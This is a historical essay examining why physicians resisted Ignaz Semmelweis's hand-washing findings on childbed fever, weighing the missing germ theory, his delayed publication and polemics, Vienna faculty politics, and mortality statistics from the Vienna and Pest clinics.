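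This advice has some merit. A physician who thought the talk of corpses absurd could still have tried the chlorine, and without first admitting that he had killed his patients. But leaving out the theory would not have answered the post hoc objection that Klein and the Paris editor made. It would probably have strengthened it, because a result with no explanation is easier to attribute to chance.

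One of the historical examples in the article by Lynøe and colleagues also counts against their argument. In the mid-eighteenth century the naval physician James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who received citrus fruit recovered within a week. Nobody knew what in the fruit cured them, so this was close to a black-box trial, yet the British navy took more than forty years to act on it. Lynøe and colleagues attribute the delay to Lind's lack of authority. They may be right, but if so, leaving out the mechanism was not enough to get the result accepted.

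They also believe, wrongly, that the much better results of 1848 stayed unpublished until Semmelweis's book. The results were public by the end of 1849, and Wieger's figure for 1848 had not persuaded the Paris editor.

Semmelweis needed a theory for practical reasons too. He chose chlorine because of his theory, and after the deaths of October 1847 he relied on it again when he required disinfection between patients as well as on entry. Someone who knew only that washing on entry had worked would have had no obvious reason to change the routine.

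### Hygiene without germs

If the lack of a germ theory explained the resistance, physicians elsewhere should also have resisted hand hygiene until they had one. Many in Britain did not, although they could not say what passed from patient to patient any better than Semmelweis could. Lynøe and colleagues write that chlorine washing was already in use in the British Isles because physicians there had accepted early on that the disease was contagious.

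But British physicians had smallpox as a model. It explained little about the mechanism, since nobody could say what the infecting matter was or how it grew, but it made Levy's question less troubling. Fewer physicians would have thought of the comparison on most of the Continent, where miasma theory dominated and contagion was controversial. The British case therefore suggests that physicians needed to be able to fit the washing into a familiar pattern, but did not need to know about bacteria.

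### Mayrhofer's organisms

In the 1860s Carl Mayrhofer, a physician in Semmelweis's old clinic, reported the living agent that Semmelweis's theory had lacked. Mayrhofer became second assistant to Braun in 1862, and Braun urged him to investigate the cause of childbed fever and offered to pay for the work himself. Mayrhofer found nothing at first because the clinic's microscope was too weak. Braun helped obtain a better one, and Mayrhofer then found microorganisms, which he called vibrions, in uterine discharges from more than a hundred living and dead patients.

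One especially common form, the vibrions, moved, fermented sugar solutions and could not live in acid. Mayrhofer injected fluids containing vibrions into rabbits that had just given birth. The rabbits all died, with damage similar to that in women with childbed fever. He then grew vibrions in a solution of sugar and ammonia, filtered them from other products of decay, and injected them into more rabbits, with the same result.

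In his second and more important experiment, Mayrhofer tried to separate the living organisms from the dead matter. Semmelweis had put whole pus into his animals, so nobody could tell which part of it did the harm. Mayrhofer's experiment offered an answer to Levy, because organisms that could multiply in a flask could presumably multiply in a patient. By 1865 Mayrhofer had also concluded that the examining finger usually carried the infection and that every case had the same necessary cause. Carter infers that he had accepted Semmelweis's view, although Mayrhofer never mentioned him, perhaps because Mayrhofer's chief was Braun.

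A report of his first lecture describes an audience listening in "attentive suspense", but his colleagues in Vienna soon lost interest. In Berlin, H. Fischer confirmed in 1864 that the organisms were present, but he doubted that they caused the disease and also found microorganisms in healthy mothers. In 1868 David Haussmann reported vibrions in healthy women three and a half days after delivery, and many writers took this as a refutation.

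The refutation was weak, because Mayrhofer had himself reported vibrions in healthy women, from the fifth day on, and did not claim that they made every woman ill. Finding the organism in a healthy person shows that it is not sufficient to cause the disease, but it may still be necessary. But "vibrion" was a loose name for many kinds of organism, and Mayrhofer admitted that his experiments were not fully conclusive. Physicians who doubted him were doubting a plausible candidate for the cause, not an established germ theory.

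Semmelweis's work had some influence. Wilhelm Waldeyer, an important researcher on infected wounds, cited it as the first evidence that parasites caused childbed fever (Carter 1982, *Semmelweis esetleges hatása Kari Mayrhoferra és a tizenkilencedik századi etiológiai elméletek kidolgozóira*).

Braun's case suggests that a belief in germs would not have been enough to win the argument for Semmelweis. Braun had been writing about germs since 1855, but he thought they travelled through the air, and he called this a new, material version of the old miasma. He therefore recommended ventilation, and in 1864 the clinic installed an expensive new system under his leadership. When other researchers began to find microorganisms in women's genitals, physicians at first took the discovery as support for Braun. To see why hands mattered, physicians also needed to know how the germs reached the patient,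 and Semmelweis had been ahead of Braun on that question since 1847.

### Lister and Pasteur

Joseph Lister, the British surgeon who introduced antiseptic surgery, seems to offer the clearest contrast with Semmelweis. In 1870 he compared deaths after operations before and after he began using antiseptics. Lynøe and colleagues count 75 patients and calculate a p-value of 0.005. His study covered far fewer patients than the Vienna figures and had no second clinic for comparison, so it was more open to the post hoc objection. Yet Lynøe and colleagues report that surgeons accepted his method fairly quickly.

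Lister could draw on Pasteur's germ theory, which Semmelweis did not have. But Lynøe and colleagues point to other differences. Lister concentrated on the air above the wound, which suited believers in miasma and did not put the blame on surgeons' hands. Surgeons also badly needed better results. Anaesthesia, introduced in 1846, had led to many more operations and more deaths, and their reputation had suffered. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much the theory contributed to the difference in reception.

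Lister's success may not have been easy either. An article in *Orvostörténeti közlemények 81* (1977), a Hungarian journal of medical history, argues that Pasteur and Lister had to fight for their ideas, as Holmes and Semmelweis had. Its example is a debate on childbed fever at the Paris Academy of Medicine in March 1879. By then Pasteur had seen chains of rounded organisms in the wombs, abdominal cavities and blood clots of dead mothers, and was convinced that they were the most common cause of the infection. According to Pasteur's biographer René Dubos, whom the article quotes, physicians still did not regard the disease as contagious and attributed it to a mysterious metabolic disorder.

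German obstetricians had moved toward the infection theory earlier. In 1868, eleven years before the Paris debate, Max Boehr presented it to the obstetrical society in Berlin, drawing heavily on Semmelweis. Carter found only one speaker in the reported discussion who objected, and he merely thought that the fever had other causes too. Boehr recommended the theory because it gave a single, clear explanation of many facts that earlier theories had left unconnected.

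Boehr also cited Mayrhofer, and Pasteur's work on fermentation had by then made living agents much easier to believe in, so the Berlin physicians were better placed to accept the infection theory than Levy had been twenty years before. Still, they accepted it before anyone had firmly identified the organism, while some in Paris still rejected it when Pasteur was observing the organism under his microscope.

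### How much the missing mechanism explains

The missing germ theory explains resistance to the washing itself least well. Klein and the Paris editor doubted that washing had caused the fall in deaths, and they could not have worked out from knowing about bacteria whether an epidemic had happened to end in June 1847. That knowledge would have made them readier to believe in the washing, which was important while there were few figures but less so with each month that deaths stayed low.

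The missing germ theory explains considerably more about resistance to the local-cause claim. Levy asked how so little matter could kill, Seyfert asked how it got into the blood, and Scanzoni saw that large injections into rabbits did not settle either question. These were fair objections. Semmelweis had partial answers, and an agent that multiplied would have fully answered Levy's question.

The gap was also serious for the universal claim, because when a woman fell ill and nobody could find a source of infection, Semmelweis could not check whether she had absorbed decaying matter. Mayrhofer could look for vibrions and used them to diagnose the disease. But physicians who defined childbed fever by its symptoms could have accepted that vibrions caused some cases and still blamed chilling or fright for the rest. Semmelweis would also have had to persuade them to change the definition.

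If physicians had known in 1847 that living germs caused the fever, they would probably have spent less time arguing about whether a trace of contamination could kill. They might not have washed their hands any sooner, since Braun believed in germs but relied on ventilation.

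## Presentation, silence and faculty politics

Another explanation blames Semmelweis himself. He left his friends to announce the discovery, published no full account for thirteen years and then called his critics murderers. All of that is true, but it can explain the resistance only if it happened before physicians made up their minds.

### How the news travelled

Semmelweis did tell people about his findings at first. Hebra mentioned in his announcement of December 1847, reprinted in the collected edition of Semmelweis's writings, that Semmelweis had already informed the heads of several maternity hospitals himself. According to a 2004 New York Review of Books article on *The Doctors' Plague*, a biography by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland, Semmelweis and his students wrote to leading obstetricians across Europe in 1847. By April 1848 Hebra had favourable letters from Michaelis in Kiel and Tilanus,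 a professor in Amsterdam.

Charles Routh's report to a London medical society in November 1848 was clear about the cause and the remedy, but it met with scepticism. A listener named Webster replied that Vienna was "the most unhealthy place in Europe", and that its hospital was damp, badly ventilated and dirty. He did not explain why only one of the hospital's two clinics suffered so badly from these conditions.

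On 23 February 1849, Carl Haller gave the society of physicians in Vienna detailed figures. The society then invited Semmelweis to speak, but he did not. In *Semmelweis Ignác Fülöp (1818–1865) és a bécsi orvosi iskola* (Semmelweis and the Vienna medical school), the historian Erna Lesky stresses that he left the whole struggle of early 1849 to his teachers and friends.

Skoda spoke for Semmelweis again on 18 October 1849, in a lecture to the Imperial Academy of Sciences. Sinclair relates that Skoda prepared the lecture from notes he had borrowed from Semmelweis. Skoda called the discovery one of the most important in medicine. He first ruled out an epidemic and the other usual explanations, much as Semmelweis had. He then argued that physicians already knew rotting animal matter could poison the blood through a wound, and that birth leaves a large wound in the womb. The examiners' hands were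 the only route he could find by which such matter would reach many more women in the First Clinic than in the Second.

Skoda's lecture omitted living patients as a source of infection. Sinclair writes that Semmelweis noticed this at once but was too loyal to correct his champion. Skoda also suggested that carelessness was to blame for childbed fever in the Prague clinic. According to Carter and Carter in *Resorption fever*, this outraged the Prague obstetricians Scanzoni and Seyfert, who denied that matter from corpses was causing the disease there. Scanzoni became one of Semmelweis's bitterest opponents, but this first clash was over Skoda's remarks.

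Semmelweis finally addressed the society of physicians on 15 May 1850. The society's chronicle, which Lesky quotes, described the talk as a true triumph of medical research. A society is likely to be generous in its own chronicle, and Zipfel, for one, was not convinced, but Semmelweis clearly had a willing audience in Vienna. He did not publish the lecture, and he left the city five months later.

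### Why he did not publish

Lynøe and colleagues count seven papers by Semmelweis on childbed fever between 1857 and 1860. Before 1857, physicians outside his circle had to rely on other people's accounts, which contained mistakes. Hebra got both of his percentages wrong, and Wieger had to guess at the deaths for half of 1847. Even the minutes of the January 1849 faculty meeting at which Skoda presented the results wrongly pair the 56 deaths from June to December 1847 with the 1,534 births from January to May. Semmelweis could have corrected all of these errors with one page of monthly returns.

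His silence also hurt his career. After Klein died in 1856, a committee of three professors considered candidates for his chair. Lesky published its report in *Semmelweis Ignácra (1818–1865) vonatkozó bécsi iratok* (Vienna documents on Semmelweis). The committee praised Semmelweis's work on the origin of childbed fever, but regretted that he had published nothing in recent years to compare with the other candidates' writings, and so could not rank him as high as it would have liked. This may have been a polite excuse, but one of the three, Franz Schuh, had signed a protest in 1849 defending Semmelweis's reputation as a teacher, so the committee was not made up entirely of his enemies.

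Semmelweis wrote in the preface to his book that he had stayed silent because he disliked all polemics and had believed he could "leave it to time to break a path for the truth". Lynøe and colleagues conclude that his silence was largely intentional, and that he was able to communicate with other physicians, since the book records at least twenty exchanges with professors and hospital directors. They are probably right that he was able to. But he wrote the preface more than a decade later, when he had a decision to justify, and he can still be blamed for choosing to stay silent.

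Kadar and Croft offer a better excuse for Semmelweis's silence in 1849 and early 1850: he was doing the rabbit experiments to answer Klein's objection before he published. That excuse doesn't cover the period after the experiments ended in the summer of 1850. According to Sinclair, Klein also refused him access to the clinic's records. This would have made a full statistical account harder to write, though Haller and Skoda had already obtained yearly figures.

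Another common explanation, that he felt vulnerable in Vienna as a Jewish Hungarian who spoke poor German, conflicts with his 1846 application for the assistant's post. In the application, which Lesky printed, Semmelweis gave his religion as Catholic and cited his baptismal certificate. The New York Review of Books repeats the explanation and describes his father as a Jewish grocer. His Hungarian origin and his dislike of writing remain possible explanations, and there is better evidence for his dislike of writing. In a remark quoted in *Pictures from the Past of the Healing Arts* (2000), he said that his whole nature was repelled by "any kind of paper warfare".

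### The book and the open letters

Semmelweis did not publish a full account until the end of October 1860, and it ran to more than 500 pages. The first part contains the argument and most of the sixty-three tables. In the second he attacks his critics one by one. He wrote that his students knew enough to "laugh Virchow to scorn", referring to Rudolf Virchow, the leading pathologist in Germany. By his own count he devoted 103 pages to Scanzoni alone. His biographer Fritz Schürer von Waldheim, whom Sinclair cites, called the book a monstrosity and thought the Göttingen obstetrician Eduard von Siebold might have read it if it had been clear and concise.

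The book received harsh reviews, and Semmelweis responded with open letters. He addressed the first two, published as *Zwei offene Briefe an Dr. J. Spaeth* (1861), to Joseph Späth in Vienna and to Scanzoni, by then in Würzburg. He told Späth that the "puerperal sun" that rose in Vienna in 1847 had not enlightened Späth's mind. He blamed one complication after another on blood spoiled by "absorbed decomposed animal-organic matter", repeating the phrase five times in a single sentence.

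He then presented Späth with a calculation. From 1849 to 1858 the two Vienna clinics had lost 2,674 of 75,134 women. Semmelweis allowed one death in every hundred women for self-infection, which nobody could prevent, and counted the other 1,924 as avoidable. In Sinclair's translation, he wrote, "In this massacre you, Herr Professor, have participated," and "The homicide must cease". The calculation depends on his universal claim, because it attributes every death above one in a hundred to decaying matter that someone brought to the patient. Späth did not accept that claim, so the calculation could not persuade him, yet Semmelweis used it to call him an accomplice to the deaths.

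Semmelweis's letter to Scanzoni contains a good argument as well as insults. One of Scanzoni's pupils had described an outbreak at the Würzburg maternity hospital in early 1859, in which 30 of 99 women fell ill and 9 died. The pupil blamed unspecified atmospheric influences and pointed out that students had been kept away from the births. Semmelweis replied that somebody must still have examined the women, since there had been four forceps deliveries. Two rooms in the building held gynaecological patients, whose diseases often produced decaying matter, and Scanzoni and his assistant could have carried it to the labour room. Anyone in Würzburg could have checked this. But in the same letter Semmelweis called the doctors and midwives of the whole district colossal ignoramuses who killed out of ignorance. He ended by telling Scanzoni that history could justly remember him as a "medical Nero".

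It is hard to tell how many readers the length of Semmelweis's book put off. Siebold's case is a partial test, because Semmelweis also sent him an open letter summarising the whole doctrine. Sinclair reports that after receiving it, Siebold wrote sarcastically of having been scorched by Semmelweis's rays. The short version did not persuade him, though by then he may have been reacting to the tone.

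### Blaming his character

Nuland has made the fullest case against Semmelweis, beginning with an article in 1979. He argues that Semmelweis had powerful friends and a medical school that was turning towards science, but wasted these advantages when he refused to publish, deserted his supporters and fled to Hungary out of cowardice. Nuland attributes this behaviour to a "self-destroying psyche" and considers Semmelweis's lonely fight "largely his own fault". Others blame Semmelweis's conduct without diagnosing him. According to Kadar and Croft, Loudon and other historians think that Skoda's talk of corpses misled people and that Semmelweis's long delay let the misunderstanding persist. Donald Gillies, cited by Lynøe and colleagues, thinks Semmelweis's book was too long and too self-promoting, and that more of his fellow doctors might have read a shorter one.

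Nicholas Kadar, in *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* (2018), calls the emphasis on Semmelweis's character flaws a myth created over the previous forty years. He argues that most leading obstetricians rejected the doctrine because it conflicted with every existing theory of the disease. According to the New York Review of Books, Nuland judges Semmelweis, a practising obstetrician, by the standards of modern research and shows little sympathy for a man who later became seriously ill.

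The criticism is older than Kadar suggests. Sinclair, who admired Semmelweis, wrote in 1909 that he was "in a sense his worst enemy himself". Semmelweis was harsher on himself. In the letter to Späth, he wrote that thousands upon thousands of mothers and infants who had died since 1847 would have lived if he had not kept silent. He exaggerated his own power by assuming that his corrections would have been believed, but the charge that his silence did harm dates back at least to this letter.

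Kadar has a stronger case against the psychological part. Nuland infers unworthiness and megalomania from behaviour that has simpler explanations, such as a dislike of writing and an insecure job. The dates also count against the idea that Semmelweis's manner caused the rejection. Levy objected in 1848, Klein in 1849 and the Paris editor in 1850, and Braun published his thirty causes in 1855. None of them could have been reacting to a book and letters that appeared after 1860. His rudeness can help explain only how people received him from then on.

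Semmelweis's silence came early enough to matter, and Wieger's article is a rough test of how much. Wieger had seen the washing begin, described the theory accurately and was not rude to Semmelweis's superiors, yet the Paris editor rejected his conclusion. Kadar and Croft take this as evidence that critics objected to the proof and not to the way Semmelweis's friends had presented it. They are right that a misunderstanding about corpses was not the obstacle in Paris. But Wieger was a little-known doctor without the monthly figures, which were the best answer to the editor's objection, so his failure is poor evidence that a full account by Semmelweis in 1849 would have failed too.

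### The inquiry that never met

Lesky searched the medical faculty's files for 1846 to 1857 and found a wider conflict than the one in older biographies, which describe a reactionary professor persecuting a brilliant assistant. Reformers led by Skoda and the pathologist Rokitansky wanted the faculty to govern itself, and defenders of the old order, led by the eye specialist Anton von Rosas, opposed them. Lesky considers Rosas, more than Klein, the leader of the opposition to Semmelweis.

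On 16 January 1849 Skoda proposed that the faculty investigate why deaths in the First Clinic had been so high and had then fallen. Sinclair writes that Klein and his allies bitterly opposed the proposal from the start. According to the minutes, Klein remarked that earlier commissions had failed to find the cause, and the meeting, with Klein present, then agreed unanimously to appoint a commission of three. The faculty elected Skoda, Rokitansky and Schuh by secret ballot.

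Klein protested in writing four days later. He argued that it was senseless to study an epidemic at a time and place where it no longer existed, a poor argument because the commission could have compared past records. He also complained that Skoda was his personal enemy and would be both accuser and judge, and he reasonably demanded impartial experts. Lynøe and colleagues suggest that he was offended at being left off the commission, which is plausible, though in the protest he mentioned only bias and his honour.

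The faculty then split over whether it had the power to hold such an inquiry. Skoda's side answered in a statement that the faculty had a duty to the state and to humanity. The statement set a modest scientific aim of finding and removing whatever had caused the excess deaths in the First Clinic, rather than explaining every case of childbed fever. Seven men signed it and seven signed the reply, including Schuh, who had been elected to the commission.

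In his reply, Klein took credit for the washing. He wrote that he had introduced it at his assistant's suggestion, since an assistant could not have done so alone, and that he was entitled to study the question undisturbed. He called the commission a hateful inquisition and accused Skoda of hurrying to publish an unproven discovery to help a protégé.

The ministry ended the matter on 8 April 1849 by referring the faculty to an earlier order on the limits of its powers. In the same letter it told Klein and Bartsch, the professor in charge of the Second Clinic, to make sure their staff carried out the chlorine washing conscientiously. The documents therefore support the charge that faculty politics blocked an inquiry that might have settled the dispute, but not the claim that Klein or the ministry tried to stop the washing.

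### Losing the post

The day after it sent that letter, the ministry refused to extend Semmelweis's contract. Klein had earlier supported him. In February 1846 he recommended Semmelweis for the post over a candidate with broader training, and in November 1848 he gave him a favourable certificate. By late February 1849 Klein wanted Braun instead.

Breit, the previous assistant, had been granted two more years, which contradicts Klein's argument that a two-year appointment already included the only extension allowed. Klein's other complaints were personal. In a memorandum of 28 March he wrote that Semmelweis, trusting in his supposed discovery and his friends on the faculty, had ignored instructions and operated just before the professor's rounds so that Klein could not demonstrate to the students. Klein also blamed him for a newborn's death. He wrote all this to defeat an appeal, four months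 after praising Semmelweis, and nobody seems to have recorded Semmelweis's answer. Rokitansky, who supported the extension, agreed that the two men were badly at odds.

Kadar argues that the reformers used Semmelweis's work in their fight over academic freedom and so turned Klein against him. Skoda's motion came after the certificate and before the refusal, which fits this explanation. But Klein insisted that the insubordination had begun earlier, and we cannot tell from the documents whether the politics or the insubordination mattered more to him.

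Lesky accuses Rosas of using whichever rules, old or new, kept the faculty from helping Semmelweis. Rosas did argue both that the faculty had no power to appoint a commission and that one would violate a professor's freedom of research. But he was more consistent about the assistant's post. In the minutes of 7 December 1848, before Skoda's motion, he was already arguing that professors should choose their own assistants. Skoda agreed, provided the faculty was present, and Rokitansky wanted the choice to be unconditional. Three months later, Semmelweis lost his job because of that principle.

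The Hungarian biographer István Benedek thought that Skoda was fighting for university autonomy, not for Semmelweis. That may be true of some of the speeches, but it does not explain why Skoda, Rokitansky and two colleagues recommended Semmelweis for Klein's chair in 1856, six years after he had left, against the majority. They argued that only a convinced supporter would carry out the preventive measures strictly enough to test them.

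Lesky also corrected the usual story of Semmelweis's departure. Semmelweis applied in February 1850 for a licence to teach as an unpaid lecturer, and the faculty unanimously found him qualified. The ministry refused at first because it had not decided whether such lecturers could use corpses, and it held up another doctor's application for the same reason. In May he applied again, asking to teach only on a mannequin, and on 1 October he received that licence. Biographers had treated the restriction as a humiliation devised by his enemies, and Semmelweis gave it as his reason for leaving. Ehrentheil (1977), in *Oliver Wendell Holmes és Semmelweis Ignác egy és negyed századról visszatekintve*, instead follows Lesky in calling the licence the first big victory for Semmelweis's friends. Lesky's evidence concerns the ministry's actions, so we can only guess whether Semmelweis still felt humiliated.

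### The revolution of 1848

The 1848 revolution had one well-documented effect on the case. In March the government promised to abolish the office of vice-director, which had controlled the professors, and to let the faculty govern itself. The law took effect only on 30 September 1849, so the office still had its powers during the disputes over the commission and the post. Rosas had become acting vice-director on 30 December 1848.

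There is less evidence that Semmelweis was punished for his politics. According to The New York Review of Books, he supported the Academic Legion, an armed body of students and younger staff, and angered the hospital's old guard by lecturing in the Legion's uniform. This may well have annoyed Klein. But in the passages that Lesky published, neither Klein nor Rosas mentions it, although both were looking for reasons to get rid of Semmelweis.

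None of these quarrels can explain why Levy in Copenhagen or an editor in Paris was unconvinced. Vienna's politics affected foreign opinion mainly by preventing the inquiry that could have produced better evidence.

### The guilt of the doctors

If Semmelweis was right, physicians had killed thousands of women and infants with their own hands. Lynøe and colleagues think this responsibility, the threat to reputations and the embarrassment of doing worse than midwives were probably important reasons for the resistance. Klein had more to fear than most because routine dissection began and deaths rose when he took over.

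This inference is reasonable but hard to test, since few people would write down that they rejected a theory because it made them feel guilty. The nearest thing to direct evidence is the outrage in Prague when Skoda hinted at carelessness. Scanzoni and Seyfert may have been defending their consciences, or they may simply have believed the accusation was false.

Guilt also affected people differently. Semmelweis blamed himself for the deaths of April 1847 and became more determined. Johann Chiari, an obstetrician and a close relative of Klein's by marriage, came to accept Semmelweis's views, according to the professors who recommended Semmelweis in 1856. Bartsch, whose clinic trained midwives, had much less to feel guilty about, yet in March 1849 he raised the same doubts as Klein. He attributed the low mortality of 1848 to a favourable year, pointed out that severe fever also struck the midwives'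 clinic, and recommended that the First Clinic continue washing to find out whether it worked.

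## How far he was rejected

Physicians could reject Semmelweis's theory, refuse to wash their hands, or get rid of Semmelweis himself, and the same person could take different views on each. Bartsch, for example, questioned the washing but wanted it to continue. The familiar story treats all three as one event. Almost everyone rejected the theory that childbed fever had a single cause, and the death figures after March 1849 help show whether doctors also gave up the washing.

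### The First Clinic under Braun

Semmelweis wrote that Carl Braun, who took over as assistant, abandoned chlorine washing. Jadraque and Carter checked this against the returns in Braun's textbook and in Semmelweis's own book. In the 22 months of washing under Semmelweis, from June 1847 to March 1849, they counted 142 deaths among 6,495 women, or 2.19 per cent. They applied that rate to the women admitted from April 1849 to December 1853, when Braun was assistant. About 66 more women died (95 per cent interval 11 to 122) than would have died at that rate, or 13 a year. If mortality had returned to its 1846 level, the excess would have been about 2,208.

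Two of their figures need correcting. They give 3,456 admissions for 1848, but the returns have 3,556, which lowers Semmelweis's rate to 2.15 per cent and raises the excess under Braun to about 70. Their rate for 1846, 13.69 per cent, comes from monthly returns that include fewer women than the yearly ones. With the yearly rate of 11.4 per cent, the 2,208 becomes about 1,800, which is still an enormous contrast. The whole of Braun's excess comes from one bad year, 1852. In the rest of his time as assistant, the death rate was 2.1 per cent, slightly below Semmelweis's.

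Braun wrote in the textbook that from 1849 to 1852 the staff enforced the washing very strictly, even in the Second Clinic, where it was new. He believed childbed fever had thirty causes, so he could enforce the washing without accepting Semmelweis's theory.

Semmelweis judged Braun more harshly on much the same figures. He calculated that Braun's precautions had prevented 837 deaths in 1849–1853 and 1858, compared with the period before the washing, but that 317 of the women who died would have lived at the 1848 death rate. Jadraque and Carter object that 1848 was Semmelweis's best year, and that he compared it with Braun's whole record. By that standard, Semmelweis had 57 avoidable deaths in his 22 months. In Braun's best twelve months, April 1850 to March 1851, 45 of 3,810 women died, or 1.18 per cent, compared with 1.20 per cent in Semmelweis's best twelve months, February 1848 to January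 1849.

Noakes and colleagues repeat the usual account, in which Braun did not enforce the washing and deaths in both clinics began to rise after his appointment. Jadraque and Carter reply that Noakes and colleagues misread their own graph. The line they cite on it marks Semmelweis's departure for Pest in October 1850, but Braun was appointed in March 1849, and deaths fell between the two dates. Noakes and colleagues also admit that mortality after 1850 was not statistically higher than in 1847–1849, which undermines their conclusion that deaths rose because the washing stopped.

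Jadraque and Carter also suspect, though they could not confirm it, that the graph used only 26 of the 48 months from 1849 to 1852. Semmelweis had selected those months because the First Clinic then had more patients than the Second but a lower death rate. They therefore reject the claim that the First Clinic's mortality stayed below the Second's in those years. This is too severe, because over the four years together the First Clinic lost 2.7 per cent of its patients and the Second 3.4 per cent, although the First did slightly worse in 1849 and 1850.

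### The bad years after 1853

Jadraque and Carter's count ends just before the First Clinic's worst year since 1846. Lynøe and colleagues cite the peak of 9.1 per cent in 1854 and think the clinic continued the washing only half-heartedly after Semmelweis left. The rates below come from the yearly counts in Semmelweis's book.

| Year | First Clinic, deaths / women | Rate (%) | Second Clinic, deaths / women | Rate (%) |
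|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1849 | 103 / 3,858 | 2.7 | 87 / 3,371 | 2.6 |
| 1850 | 74 / 3,745 | 2.0 | 54 / 3,261 | 1.7 |
| 1851 | 75 / 4,194 | 1.8 | 121 / 3,395 | 3.6 |
| 1852 | 181 / 4,471 | 4.0 | 192 / 3,360 | 5.7 |
| 1853 | 94 / 4,221 | 2.2 | 67 / 3,480 | 1.9 |
| 1854 | 400 / 4,393 | 9.1 | 210 / 3,396 | 6.2 |
| 1855 | 198 / 3,659 | 5.4 | 174 / 2,938 | 5.9 |
| 1856 | 156 / 3,925 | 4.0 | 125 / 3,070 | 4.1 |
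| 1857 | 124 / 4,220 | 2.9 | 83 / 3,795 | 2.2 |
| 1858 | 86 / 4,203 | 2.0 | 60 / 4,179 | 1.4 |

Lynøe and colleagues describe a slow increase in the death rate in the early 1850s, but the rate in 1853 was close to Semmelweis's, and it then quadrupled within a year. From 1854 to 1858, about 525 more women died in the First Clinic than would have died at his rate. Anyone who cites Jadraque and Carter's result to show that Vienna simply carried on as before is leaving out those deaths, which the result does not cover.

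However, mortality was also high in the Second Clinic in 1854 and 1855. If the only change had been that the medical students stopped washing their hands, the First Clinic's death rate should have returned to about six percentage points above the Second's. It was 2.9 points higher in 1854 and slightly lower in 1855. Over the whole decade, the First Clinic lost 3.6 per cent of its patients and the Second 3.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 and 3.9 per cent from 1841 to 1846. The large excess that Semmelweis had set out to explain never came back for more than a year.

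Braun claimed that washing was strict in the Second Clinic up to 1852, but the clinic lost 5.7 per cent of its patients that year. Either the washing was less strict than he said, or it could not stop whatever was killing women there.

Braun, who became professor in 1856, later admitted that his clinic had gone without chlorine. Schürer von Waldheim (1905), in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis. Sein Leben und Wirken*, reprints Braun's report from the mid-1860s. In the winter months of 1857 to 1860, the clinic used soap and no other chemicals, and 2.7 per cent of patients died. In the winter months of 1861 to 1863, the staff used chemicals "systematically and diligently", and 4.1 per cent died. Braun credited the clinic's later good health mainly to ventilation, dry warmed sheets and better-isolated latrines.

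This is a weak argument against chlorine. Braun was comparing seven winters of a disease that came in outbreaks, the kind of before-and-after reasoning that critics had held against Semmelweis. But his report also weakens Jadraque and Carter's inference that the washing continued because mortality was low. Braun's clinic had fairly low mortality in winters when, by his own account, the washing had stopped. For 1849 to 1852, the better evidence is Braun's statement in the textbook, together with the ministry's order of April 1849 that both clinics wash conscientiously.

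### Kiel, Copenhagen, Britain and America

In Kiel, Michaelis adopted chlorine washing within months of hearing about it. C. T. Litzmann, who described the Halle outbreak of 1840 and later became professor at Kiel, had already recommended in 1844 that doctors and midwives who attended the sick wash often in chlorine water to destroy any contagion on them. Braun's report gave him priority over Semmelweis. But Litzmann had only made a recommendation, for use during outbreaks, while Semmelweis had made washing a daily rule and counted the results.

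In Copenhagen, Levy rejected both the theory and the figures in an 1848 essay. Semmelweis did not learn of the essay until ten years later, and then answered it in his book. Lynøe and colleagues consider the disagreement between Levy and Semmelweis largely rational.

British doctors already took precautions against contagion, so they had less to adopt from Semmelweis. They also had less reason to be interested in corpses. Noakes and colleagues cite the historian John Waller, who points out that maternity hospitals in Britain and France seldom had a morgue, so Semmelweis's theory seemed to explain a peculiarity of Vienna. Doctors could take precautions without believing that the disease had a single cause. In 1863 Robert Johns, writing in a Dublin journal, called the causes of inflammation after childbirth "legion" and included contagion, poor ventilation, grief over having been seduced, mistakes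 in diet and getting up too soon.

An American notice of January 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, was enthusiastic about Semmelweis's work. Its anonymous writer, whose text came from a medical journal in Charleston, thought he had brought "overwhelming testimony" that physicians and attendants carried the disease from patient to patient. The notice described the chlorine solution and the nail brush, and reported that mortality had fallen from between ten and fifteen per cent to one per cent. However, it praised him for proving that the disease was contagious, which he denied. The influential obstetrician Charles Meigs rejected the idea of contagion altogether. According to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, Meigs asked how a poison could kill women who were pregnant or had just given birth and spare everyone else. Semmelweis could have cited the case of Kolletschka,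 whom the poison had also killed.

### Practice at Pest

At Pest, Semmelweis could run a maternity ward by his own rules. His predecessor as professor, Ede Flórián Birly, had thought childbed fever came from the bowel. According to Noakes and colleagues, yearly mortality under Semmelweis ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 per cent between 1850 and 1858. In eight of those nine years it was lower than in Vienna's First Clinic, but it did not differ significantly from the Second Clinic's.

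The two worst years at Pest were 1857 and 1858. Semmelweis blamed dirty bed linen, which the staff did not change between deliveries and the hospital had washed by the cheapest contractor. He may have been right, but his worst year was as bad as 1852 or 1856 at Vienna's First Clinic, so a bad year there is not enough to show that the doctors had stopped washing their hands.

### Opinion turns before his death

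Physicians began to accept much of Semmelweis's theory while he was alive. Schürer von Waldheim collected their statements from 1864 and 1865. In a large handbook, August Hirsch, professor of medicine in Berlin, reviewed the evidence for miasma and found the miasma theory untenable. He wrote that Semmelweis had done an immortal service to mankind, and expected everyone to recognise it soon, "apart from the one-sidedness of his view". Hirsch thought corpses were an essential source of infection but by no means the only one, and did not realise that Semmelweis agreed.

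In June 1864 a physician named Stamm told Berlin's obstetrical society that Semmelweis deserved the credit for discovering that decomposed animal matter could cause childbed fever. Three months later, at a congress in Giessen, Stamm announced that fresh air alone would make the disease disappear. Eduard Martin, who ran the Berlin maternity hospital, required hand-washing before every examination and barred students who had handled corpses from examining women on the same day. According to Sinclair, Martin took over much of Semmelweis's doctrine and believed he had discovered part of it himself.

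Buhl, a professor in Munich, described four women who had not recently given birth but had died with what looked like childbed fever after operations on the vagina or womb. He concluded that the fever was simply pyaemia that started in the genitals. Semmelweis had based his new definition on the same idea.

In Strasbourg, where 17 per cent of patients died in the school year 1860–61, the hospital's doctors still rejected Semmelweis's theory because the epidemic had also struck women in the town. But in 1864 Semmelweis's friend Lajos Markusovszky reported in his Budapest medical weekly that opponents were twisting their earlier statements to make it seem that they had been right all along.

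### What happened to his career

Semmelweis's career in Vienna ended in 1850, but he was never an outcast from medicine. He became honorary senior physician at the St Rochus Hospital in Pest in 1851, and held the university's chair of midwifery from 1855 until 1865.

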